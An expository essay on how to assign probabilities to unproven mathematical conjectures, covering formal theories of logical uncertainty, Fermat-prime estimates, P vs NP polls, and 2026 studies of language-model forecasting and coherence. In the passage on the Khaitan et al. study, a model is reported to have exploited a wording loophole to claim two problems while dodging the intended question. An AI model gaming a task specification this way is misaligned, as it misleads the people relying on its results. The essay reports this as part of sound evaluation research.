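Whether an estimator is the most accurate available is closely related to whether traders can profit from its prices. Suppose a fast trader buys or sells one share on every question at the estimator's prices and gains 10 cents a share on average. A rival estimator can copy the trader by raising the price by 0.10 where the trader buys and lowering it by 0.10 where the trader sells. This reduces the average squared error by 0.01, so the original prices were not the most accurate available. Conversely, if a rival has a lower average squared error, a trader can profit by buying where the rival's estimate is higher and selling where it is lower. Kosoy proves precise versions of both results.

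The equivalence holds only on average. An optimal estimator can make large errors on questions that rarely come up, and a trader who can choose the questions may find them. MacFie cites a theorem of Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma about whether a formula built from *and*, *or* and *not* can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time program that prices these claims will lose more than some fixed amount to a polynomial-time trader, at infinitely many formula lengths. Logical inductors avoid such traders in the long run, but only by using far more computing time than the traders do.

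The two approaches also cover different claims. A logical inductor assigns probabilities even to sentences such as "there are no odd perfect numbers". Kosoy leaves such sentences out because nobody can name a time by which a bet on them will be settled, and MacFie likewise considers only problems that a program can decide.

In MacFie's theory, an estimate also depends on the set of questions one chooses. The bettor's 24% is right for random numbers of that size that pass the three checks, but not for plates chosen by a driver who prefers products of primes. This dependence matters for the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's 1993 prediction that papers around 2100 might announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie expects such figures to be partly subjective, and warns that doubts accumulate when one result builds on others. If a theorem depends on a hundred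 independent results that are each 99% certain, the chance that they all hold is 37%.

### Testing what a hypothesis promises

An agent with good credences can still make bad decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. It never takes the $10, so it never tests that conclusion. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer propose a standard that rules out this behaviour.

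Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns what that option pays. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each time and promises a reward for taking it. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
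- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the running total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose the $10 bill counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 bill as 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10" predicts a reward of 1 and earns 1 in every test, so its total stays at 0. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, so it must eventually raise its own estimate to 1. To earn that much on average, the agent has to take the $10 nearly every time.

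Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice between a sure amount and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. Suppose the sure amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that, while another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If half of the tested digits are 1s, the second hypothesis gains 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can't reject it forever either. The same is true for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.3, and at least 0.8 when it is 0.8. If no fast method can predict the digits, the agent can earn this much only by taking the digit in the first case and the sure amount in the second. It then averages 0.65, compared with 0.55 for always taking the sure amount.

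This partially answers Savage's question about the cost of thinking. Suppose a bettor is repeatedly offered $1 for correctly naming a remote decimal digit of π, and can pay a computing service 60 cents for the answer. The hypothesis "pay the service" predicts a net gain of 40 cents and is always right, while guessing earns about 10 cents on average. An agent that meets the two conditions will learn to pay. But the theory doesn't help someone who faces the choice only once.

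The theory also handles choices that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice and then want to make the other one, which is a contradiction. An agent that learns from tests avoids this problem. It gets 0 each time it takes the second option, so any hypothesis that predicts 1 for that option soon has a poor record, and the agent ends up taking the 0.5 nearly every time. A common standard in learning theory compares an agent's rewards with what other options would have paid. That standard doesn't work here, because the option the agent doesn't take would always have paid more.

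### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth and can no longer outbid the others.

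The program also gives every hypothesis small allowances so that each has repeated chances. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but all the hypotheses together receive only about 24 in the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this amount, so over those rounds it averages at most 0.000024 per round.

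These allowances accumulate very slowly. The tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10^21 rounds to collect 0.5 from its allowance alone, although it could reach that amount sooner by winning auctions with low bids.

Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. The agent also considers only the current reward, even if its choice makes later choices worse. If the hypotheses include every program that runs within some time limit, the agent generally needs more time than that limit, although the excess can grow as slowly as one likes.

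Oesterheld and colleagues write that people could not, in practice, use any theory to decide what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture. But mathematicians do sometimes estimate probabilities for single claims, using arguments like the licence plate argument.

### Estimates that arguments can revise

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make such arguments precise. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They are mainly interested in neural networks, whose behaviour they expect to be too complicated to prove things about.

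The basic step is to multiply the probabilities of two claims when nothing is known about how they are related. For x near a large number N, x and x + 2 each have about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln N)². The expected number of twin primes then grows without limit, so the argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

Someone may later notice that if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Other connections reduce the estimate, but together the known ones still raise the expected number of twin primes by about 30%. Until someone notices that either x or x + 1 is always even, the same argument suggests that both are prime infinitely often, though 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 therefore allows for bad luck, but not for a missed connection.

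Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and a proof should have its full effect. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

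A simple estimator takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity, but its estimates can be inconsistent. Let A and B be two bits, each 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. The estimator gives each of their four possible combinations a value of 0.5. These values add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination occurs.

Multiplying probabilities at every step of a calculation does better, but fails when two steps share an input. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three random input bits, where multiplying gives a 47% chance that the final output is 1, while the true chance is 25%.

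A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. The number 7,614,829 is divisible by 271, but a bettor who kept dividing it by 7, 11, 13 and so on would become increasingly confident that it was prime, reaching about 63% just before trying 271. Someone who chose which divisions to report could therefore mislead the bettor without saying anything false.

A logical inductor can learn from experience to rely on heuristic arguments that usually give good predictions. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it wouldn't raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone showed it the argument above.

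### How many more Fermat primes to expect

The Fermat numbers are F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, and Fermat conjectured that the rest were prime too. In 1732 Euler found that F_5 is 641 × 6,700,417. Mathematicians have since shown that every Fermat number from F_5 to F_32 is composite. F_33 has about 2.6 billion digits, and nobody knows whether it is prime.

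The natural logarithm of F_n is about 2^n × ln 2. If Fermat numbers were prime as often as other numbers of their size, the expected number of primes from F33 onwards would be

1/(2^33 × ln 2) + 1/(2^34 × ln 2) + ... = 2^(−32)/ln 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10^(−10)

But Édouard Lucas proved that, for n of at least 2, every prime factor of the Fermat number F_n is one more than a multiple of 2^(n+2). This explains why the early Fermat numbers are prime. If 65,537 were composite, it would have a prime factor below 256 that is one more than a multiple of 64. The only such prime is 193, so a single division shows that 65,537 is prime.

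Lucas's result rules out every prime factor of F33 below 2^35, or about 34 billion. An ordinary number with no prime factor below B is about 1.78 × ln B times as likely to be prime as a random number of its size, or about 43 times as likely when B is 2^35.

Larger primes of the permitted form are rare, but they divide Fermat numbers unusually often. Only about one large prime in 2^34 is one more than a multiple of 2^35. If 2 behaves like a random square modulo such a prime, the prime is about 2^34 times as likely to divide F33 as to divide an ordinary number. These two effects cancel, which leaves the increase from the missing small factors. Applying the same correction to every Fermat number from F33 onwards gives about 1.5 × 10^(−8) expected primes, or one in 67 million.

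Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, get a lower figure by counting numbers in a short interval around F_n. They divide the number of primes that are one more than a multiple of 2^(2n) by the number that are one more than a multiple of 2^(n+2). The second group stands in for all numbers whose factors have the permitted form. The ratio is 4/2^n, and summing it from n = 33 gives 4/2^32, or about 9.3 × 10^(−10).

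That result depends heavily on the choice of 2^(2n). Fermat numbers also satisfy the stricter condition with 2^(3n), and using it would reduce the total to about 7 × 10^(−20). Boklan and Conway acknowledge that a higher power gives a lower bound, and say they chose theirs to keep the interval short. But the stricter condition applies only to the numerator, so tightening it lowers the answer whether or not Fermat numbers are less likely to be prime. The estimate of 1.5 × 10^(−8) looks safer. Christiano and colleagues would like a heuristic estimator to replace informal choices, like this choice of exponent, with a rule.

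In 2016 Boklan and Conway listed F33, F34, F35, F40 and F41 as the first undecided cases. FermatSearch, a volunteer project, announced a factor of F40 in March 2021. Its announcements up to December 2025 include no factor of the other four. Removing F36 to F40, F42 and F43, which all have known factors, lowers the simple estimate from 3.4 × 10^(−10) to 2.9 × 10^(−10), and the corrected one from 1.5 × 10^(−8) to 1.3 × 10^(−8). F33 alone accounts for more than half of what remains. A test that doesn't require finding a factor could show whether F33 is prime, but it took most of a year of computer time for F24 in 1999, and F33 is 512 times as long.

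### When the heuristic misleads

Fermat's last theorem is the result that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues imagine estimating the chance of a solution without knowing the theorem.

Take n = 4 and a = 6, with b no larger than a. Any solution would make 6^4 + b^4 a fourth power between 1,296 and 2,592. The only fourth power in that range is 7^4, or 2,401, and there are six possible values of b. If the six sums fell at random among the 1,296 numbers in the range, the chance of a match would be about 6/1,296, or 0.5%. Combining such chances for all values of a gives 2.8%, which further observations then change:

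| Observation | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
| --- | --- |
| None yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a smaller solution are not new solutions | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two observations are correct, but they move the estimate away from the true value of 0. Checking more values of *a* soon brings the estimate below 0.01%.

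For n = 3 the heuristic fails badly. It predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. Because this total grows without limit, the heuristic assigns probability 1 to a solution existing. A search up to a million finds none. If the heuristic were sound, such a search would find nothing about 5% of the time, so the result gives some reason to doubt the heuristic but doesn't prove it wrong.

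The explanation is a formula that turns any solution for cubes into a much larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew this centuries before anyone proved the whole of Fermat's last theorem.

The same heuristic was right about a similar equation where Euler was wrong. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

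95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4

The credence that another Fermat prime exists should therefore be well above 1.3 × 10^(−8), or about one in 77 million. That estimate accounts for luck but not for an undiscovered connection like the one for cubes, and the chance that mathematicians have missed such a connection is surely higher than that.

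## How accurate the probabilities of mathematicians and AI systems have been

An undiscovered connection can make the estimate for any single conjecture badly wrong, as in the example of the sums of two cubes. To measure how often informed opinion goes wrong in this way, we need probabilities that people wrote down before the conjectures were settled, which are rare, and a rule for scoring them against the outcomes.

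### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). MacFie's theory also used it as a penalty. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.9² = 0.81 if the claim proves false and 0.1² = 0.01 if it proves true. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule it pays to be honest. Suppose someone's real credence in a claim is 0.7 and they state a probability s. Their expected penalty is

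0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s² = (s − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when s is 0.7. Saying 0.9 to sound more confident raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The score on a single claim shows very little about how well calibrated a forecaster is. If nine in ten of the claims a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be true, those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the squared error is still 0.81 on each false claim, compared with 0.01 on each true one. The average over many such claims is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

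### Three polls on P versus NP

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set of those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues three times on whether P equals NP. His article on all three polls appears in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

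In the 2002 poll, 61 of 100 people thought that P ≠ NP and 9 thought that P = NP. In 2012 the numbers were 126 and 12 out of 152, and in 2019 they were 109 and 15 out of 124. The share for P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88% mostly because fewer people declined to take sides. In 2002, 22 people said they didn't know, and in 2019 nobody did. Between those two polls, Gasarch had replaced email with an online form, which he suspected discouraged unusual answers, although he also thought the field had matured. Among people who picked a side, the share for P ≠ NP hardly changed, from 87% in 2002 to 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, treats the rise from 61% to 88% as growing confidence.

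The polls also don't record how strongly each respondent believes the answer they chose. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams has put the probability that P = NP at 20%, while Lance Fortnow compared people who believe P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive. Each would count as one vote for P ≠ NP. An 88% share for P ≠ NP could come from voters who are all barely persuaded or all nearly certain. Gasarch reports that 99% of the respondents known to have worked seriously on the problem chose P ≠ NP, against 87% of the rest. This suggests that people who know more about the problem are more likely to choose P ≠ NP, but it doesn't show how confident any of them are.

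Some of the answers break the laws of probability. If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder complexity classes, collapses into P. In 2019, two people answered that P = NP and that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. Gasarch thought they were confused. Good's weaker rule would allow these answers only if the two had never seen the connection.

Only the polls' predictions about timing can be scored so far. In 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents expected the question to be settled by the end of 2019. In 2012, only two people expected this. All 19 predictions were wrong, and the problem is still open in late 2026. In 2019, 26 people predicted that it would be settled in the 2020s.

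### Forecasts and bets on the Riemann hypothesis

The prime number theorem gives an estimate of the number of primes up to n, and the Riemann hypothesis concerns how accurate that estimate is. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version of the hypothesis, which is that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than √n. For n = 10^12, √n is a million, and there are about 38 billion primes up to n.

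Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that the Riemann hypothesis was "very probable" and that he had set aside the search for a proof after a few attempts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved it with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the day after the announcement.

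The Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* asked users of the public forecasting site for the probability that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100. By December 2024, 63 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 92%. The hypothesis is still unsettled, so the forecast can't be scored yet. If the hypothesis is proved by 2100, the forecast's squared error will be 0.08², or 0.0064, where 0 is a perfect score.

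Forecasts on the same site, Metaculus, were much less accurate about the date. In August 2025, the page for a question about the Collatz conjecture, set up by the user converse (2019), also listed a forecast for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved. The median was April 2044, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075. In November 2025, a different question with only 21 forecasters had a median of December 2059. The proof came more than three years before June 2030, the early end of the first forecast's range.

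These forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025, stood at 58% with 182 forecasters. The Millennium problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A 58% chance implies a median date before 2028, but in November 2025 the median for the next solution was September 2031. The two groups of forecasters were different, and people may have changed their minds in between, but it is odd that the date moved later while AI was getting better at mathematics. Anyone who could have bet at both sets of odds at the same time would have had a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a profit.

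The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk came closer in Gasarch's 2019 poll. He expected that within 20 years mathematicians would press a button and either see a proof or conclude that the problem was hopeless for humans too. Aaronson recalls that at dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked him whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he answered that one could no longer be sure.

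Bets should be better evidence than polls, because a credence is supposed to be a betting price, but the stakes can be too small to mean much. A commenter on Aaronson's post recalls a bet with another reader that somebody would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The stake was a penny, which the other reader kept. With so little at stake, the bet doesn't show whether either of them was 60% or 99% sure.

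Aaronson also bet, in words only, that the proof would stand. His main reason was that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction, while several without one had. He wasn't completely sure, because Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. He used a reference class, much as the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues built for the Benford test does, except that his class consisted of proofs rather than sentences.

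### The conjectures that AI settled in 2026

AI systems settled several well-known conjectures in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. The six below are a natural test of how much to trust a conjecture.

| Conjecture | What it claims | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | The primes are spread about as evenly as random numbers would be | True |
| VP ≠ VNP | An algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | True |
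| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n | False |
| Jacobian conjecture | A polynomial map that passes a certain local test has a polynomial inverse | False in three or more dimensions |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | False |
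| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | A space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it | False |

Someone who trusted conjectures and gave all six a credence of 0.9 would have had a squared error of 0.81 on each of the four false ones and 0.01 on each of the two true ones, an average of 0.54. Someone with no opinion, who gave each a credence of 0.5, would have done better, with an average of 0.25.

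That doesn't show that mathematicians were overconfident, because calling a statement a conjecture doesn't mean giving it a probability of 0.9. People often keep the name after they stop believing the statement, and sometimes while they are trying to refute it. For example, Freedman, Gompf and colleagues wrote in *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* that topologists had had possible counterexamples for over 30 years but no quantity that could distinguish them from the ordinary sphere. They had found a candidate for such a quantity, and a nonzero value for any knot in a certain class would have refuted the conjecture. The computations were so demanding that they had completed only two. They state no probability for the conjecture, and it would be a mistake to assume a high one, because they were using their computer time to look for a counterexample.

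The eventual disproof followed a related route. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, says that OpenAI published two proofs, one of which uses tools that Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician. Only the other proof had a Lean version, so Morrison joked that the first might be nonsense. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the papers say there are infinitely many.

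This leaves the 92% for the Riemann hypothesis as a real forecast with a good result, but it is only one forecast. A crowd's 92% forecasts should be right 92% of the time, and it would take dozens of them to distinguish that success rate from 80%.

### Why settled conjectures are not a random sample

Four of the six conjectures turned out false, but the proportion among all conjectures may differ, because whether a conjecture gets settled depends partly on whether it is true.

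A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a machine can sometimes find one by searching, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Suppose 90 of 100 conjectures are true, and AI systems prove 3 of the true ones and find counterexamples to 4 of the false ones. Four of the seven settled conjectures are then false, compared with a tenth of the whole collection. Someone who had given every conjecture a probability of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated over all 100, with an average squared error of 0.09, but their average squared error would be 0.47 on the seven that anyone can score.

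Gasarch's 2019 poll contains a neat test of whether people think about this. He asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three wise colleagues woke them at 3 a.m. to say that someone had resolved the question, and then ran off without saying which way. Most researchers think that a proof of P ≠ NP is very far off, whereas a proof of P = NP might need only one clever algorithm. So the news itself is evidence. Take someone with credence 0.95 in P ≠ NP who thinks that a resolution tomorrow is 20 times as likely if P = NP. On hearing the news, their credence in P ≠ NP should fall to

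(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.95/1.95

or about 0.49. Only 17 of the 89 people who answered switched to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised, and wrote that he would have switched. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since several of them noted that the three colleagues he had named all believed P ≠ NP, and researchers tend to prove what they are trying to prove.

Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. A conjecture with an easy counterexample is usually refuted within weeks and never becomes famous, so famous conjectures have already survived a lot of testing. *Guess Which Way?* gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a problem that people guessed correctly long before it was proved. Anyone who mainly remembers the great theorems will also recall more true conjectures than false ones.

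Surviving a lot of tests can still mean little if the tests are all of one kind. One conjecture that an AI model refuted in August 2026 says that a certain weighted surface area of a convex body is always below 2, in any number of dimensions. For a cube in d dimensions, centred at the origin with sides of length 2a, the weighted area is

2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1)

where erf is a standard function from statistics that rises from 0 towards 1. In two dimensions the largest value for any such cube is about 1.69. It rises slowly with the dimension, and in eight dimensions it is about 1.98. In nine dimensions, a cube with a = 2.4 has a weighted area of about 2.01. Somebody who had tested the conjecture on cubes in every dimension up to eight would have found no exception.

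### A language model's forecasts of its own success

That cube comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent study of how well a language model judges unsolved mathematics. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Half were little known and half moderately well known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each problem a probability of success, then worked on them until September 1 with access to the web, computation and parallel copies of itself.

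Khaitan and colleagues dropped 13 problems afterwards. Eight had already been solved by the time of the forecast, including two that the model solved while making the list. Three had no clear yes-or-no answer. For the last two, the model had used a loophole in the wording. In one of these, which concerned an equation with a parameter *a*, the model chose a = 0, which makes the equation hold automatically. Its answer was correct for the statement as written but didn't address the intended question.

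On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 0.617, which amounts to expecting about 54 solutions. It found 9.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every problem. If the forecasts had been accurate and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 10^(−24). Some problems shared a method of proof, so they weren't independent, but no plausible amount of overlap explains a shortfall that large.

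The forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at estimating the probability of solving each one. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the rest, so someone with a limited budget could use the forecasts to choose which problems to try. The ranking does little for the Brier score, though. Subtracting 0.5 from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.09, roughly the same as forecasting 10% for every problem. The evidence for the ranking is also weak, because the model solved only nine problems, eight of them among the little-known ones.

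Khaitan and colleagues describe a recurring mistake, in which the model reduced a problem to something that looked easier and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. It gave only one problem a probability of 0.90, and its attempt at that problem ended in a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether mathematicians would have forecast any better.

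The model's numbers are its estimates of its chances of finding a proof or a counterexample within a few weeks, not its credences in the conjectures. Someone can be almost certain that a conjecture is true while seeing no hope of proving it. Forecasters on Metaculus, for example, gave the Riemann hypothesis a 92% chance of being true but expected to wait decades for it to be settled. Measuring credences in the conjectures would require asking for the probability that each is true and scoring the answers on those that someone later settles, with the sampling problems described above.

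Questions with known answers are easier to score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in their answers and computed Brier scores. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser would have. The benchmark covers more than mathematics, but it too supports the conclusion that a model can be good at answering questions without being good at judging how likely its answers are to be right.

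### Whether a claim and its negation add up to 1

Calibration can't be measured until the answers are known, which may take a century for a conjecture. Researchers can test coherence sooner by asking for the probability of a claim and, separately, the probability of its negation, then checking whether the two add up to 1.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether models' probabilities add up to 1, using short texts to which exactly one of three labels applies. One model, Jev, gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.141 on average. At those probabilities, a bookie could have sold it a bet on each label, each paying $1 if correct, for a total of about $1.14 and paid back only $1. When Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, wrote out its probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When the researchers instead used the model's probabilities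 for the first word of its answer, the average difference was 0.293. The same model can therefore have different credences depending on how researchers extract them.

A model that assigns a probability of 0.70 to a statement and 0.31 to its negation is not exactly coherent, because the two must sum to 1, but it misses by only 0.01. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of statements against four constraints and found that at most 0.21% of pairs met all four exactly. But the probabilities were usually close to coherent. Making them coherent typically required changing each one by 1.5 percentage points for statements about where cities are, 5.2 for the medical uses of drugs, and 6.2 for the definitions of words.

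Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much the errors matter by how much a bookie could profit from them. They asked models for the probabilities of many related events in stock returns and computed the largest profit that a bookie could guarantee, which didn't require knowing what the stocks did. The profit grew when the events had richer logical relations, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

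None of these tests used open mathematical problems, so they are only indirect evidence about conjectures. The finding on logical relations is a bad sign, because mathematical claims are much more densely connected than stock returns. Coherence is also hard to test near 0 and 1, where almost any answers look coherent. For this reason, *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether models' answers obey the law of total probability, leaves out questions whose right answer is below 0.1 or above 0.9. Credences in famous conjectures are often in those ranges. If a model gives a conjecture 0.99 and its negation 0.02, the total is only 0.01 too high, but the second answer makes the conjecture twice as likely to be false as the first implies.

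Even a perfect total would be a weak result in mathematics. A model that answered 0.5 to every claim and every negation would pass.

### What theorem provers estimate

Programs that search for proofs also attach numbers to mathematical statements. At each point in the search, the program has one or more goals left to prove and a set of possible next steps. It has to estimate which branch is closest to a complete proof, just as a chess program has to evaluate a position it can't play out to the end.

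*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, searches for proofs. One output of its neural network proposes steps. Another estimates the expected return from the current state to the end of the proof, which amounts to a guess at how difficult the rest will be. The search gives priority to branches with high estimates but also tries some that it has rarely visited. Each time it evaluates a new state, it uses the result to update the average estimates along the path to that state. These estimates change through computation alone, as in Good's dynamic probability. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that uses a single model, with nearly the same prompt, both to propose steps and to make the estimates.

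The estimate is easier to interpret in an older system, *QEDCartographer* (2024). It trains a function V whose ideal value for a goal is γ raised to the number of steps left, where γ is a fixed number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a goal five steps from a proof has the value 0.59 and a goal 50 steps away has 0.005. Taking the logarithm to base γ recovers the number of steps. In one example, the prover has taken three steps and an estimated 2.9 remain, so it scores that branch at 5.9 and compares this total with those of other branches. *LeanProgress* (2025) predicts the number of remaining steps directly and combines it with the model's scores for the possible moves.

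V lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a credence in the goal. A false statement has no proof, so its ideal value is 0. A true statement with a 50-step proof has a value of 0.005, almost the same. The values of such a theorem and its negation are both correct, yet they add up to only 0.005, while coherent credences would add up to 1. The probabilities that Solomonoff gave to candidate proofs have the same limitation.

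Designers also disagree about how to combine goals. If a proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 10 more steps, QEDCartographer adds them and gets 13. *Reap* (2026), a prover that runs inside Lean, uses only the hardest remaining part and would get 10. Neither number is a probability, so the rules have to be judged by how many proofs they find rather than by probability theory.

*LEVER* (2026) comes closest to what Savage asked for in 1967, a theory that accounts for the cost of thinking. A language model estimates the cost of proving each open goal by assigning it to one of seven ranges, from about 1.6 to 51 cents. The search then compares the expected costs of different ways of splitting the problem. Making the estimates accounts for less than 1% of the spending. The designers compared the estimates with the real costs on a set of practice problems and used the results to decide when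 to discard one plan and try another.

LEVER deliberately multiplies the model's estimate of a proof's length by 0.2, so that the search explores more of the shorter proofs. Doing this would make a forecaster badly calibrated, but it makes sense in a search, where an estimate is good if it leads to a good next step.

### How these systems compare with the formal theories

Language models and provers learn from examples, as do the reasoners described in the formal theories. A logical inductor raises its probability for an unproved sentence because similar sentences turned out to be true, and a value network raises its estimate for a goal because similar goals had short proofs. Similarly, Solomonoff's 1956 machine estimated a new pattern's usefulness from how well its parts had worked before.

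A logical inductor provably has prices that become coherent in the limit and that no efficient trader can exploit without bound. Training gives a language model no such guarantee, and Andrews and Sarkar could compute a sure profit against the models they tested. The heuristic estimators that Christiano and colleagues are looking for would satisfy fixed rules, such as adding up correctly, whereas a network only tends to satisfy the rules that its training happened to reward.

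Neural networks produce probabilities in seconds. A logical inductor's guarantee holds only in the long run, so it wouldn't have prevented anyone from giving the Jacobian conjecture a probability of 0.9. With a language model, researchers can collect a hundred forecasts, find that they are 50 percentage points too high, and correct the next hundred.
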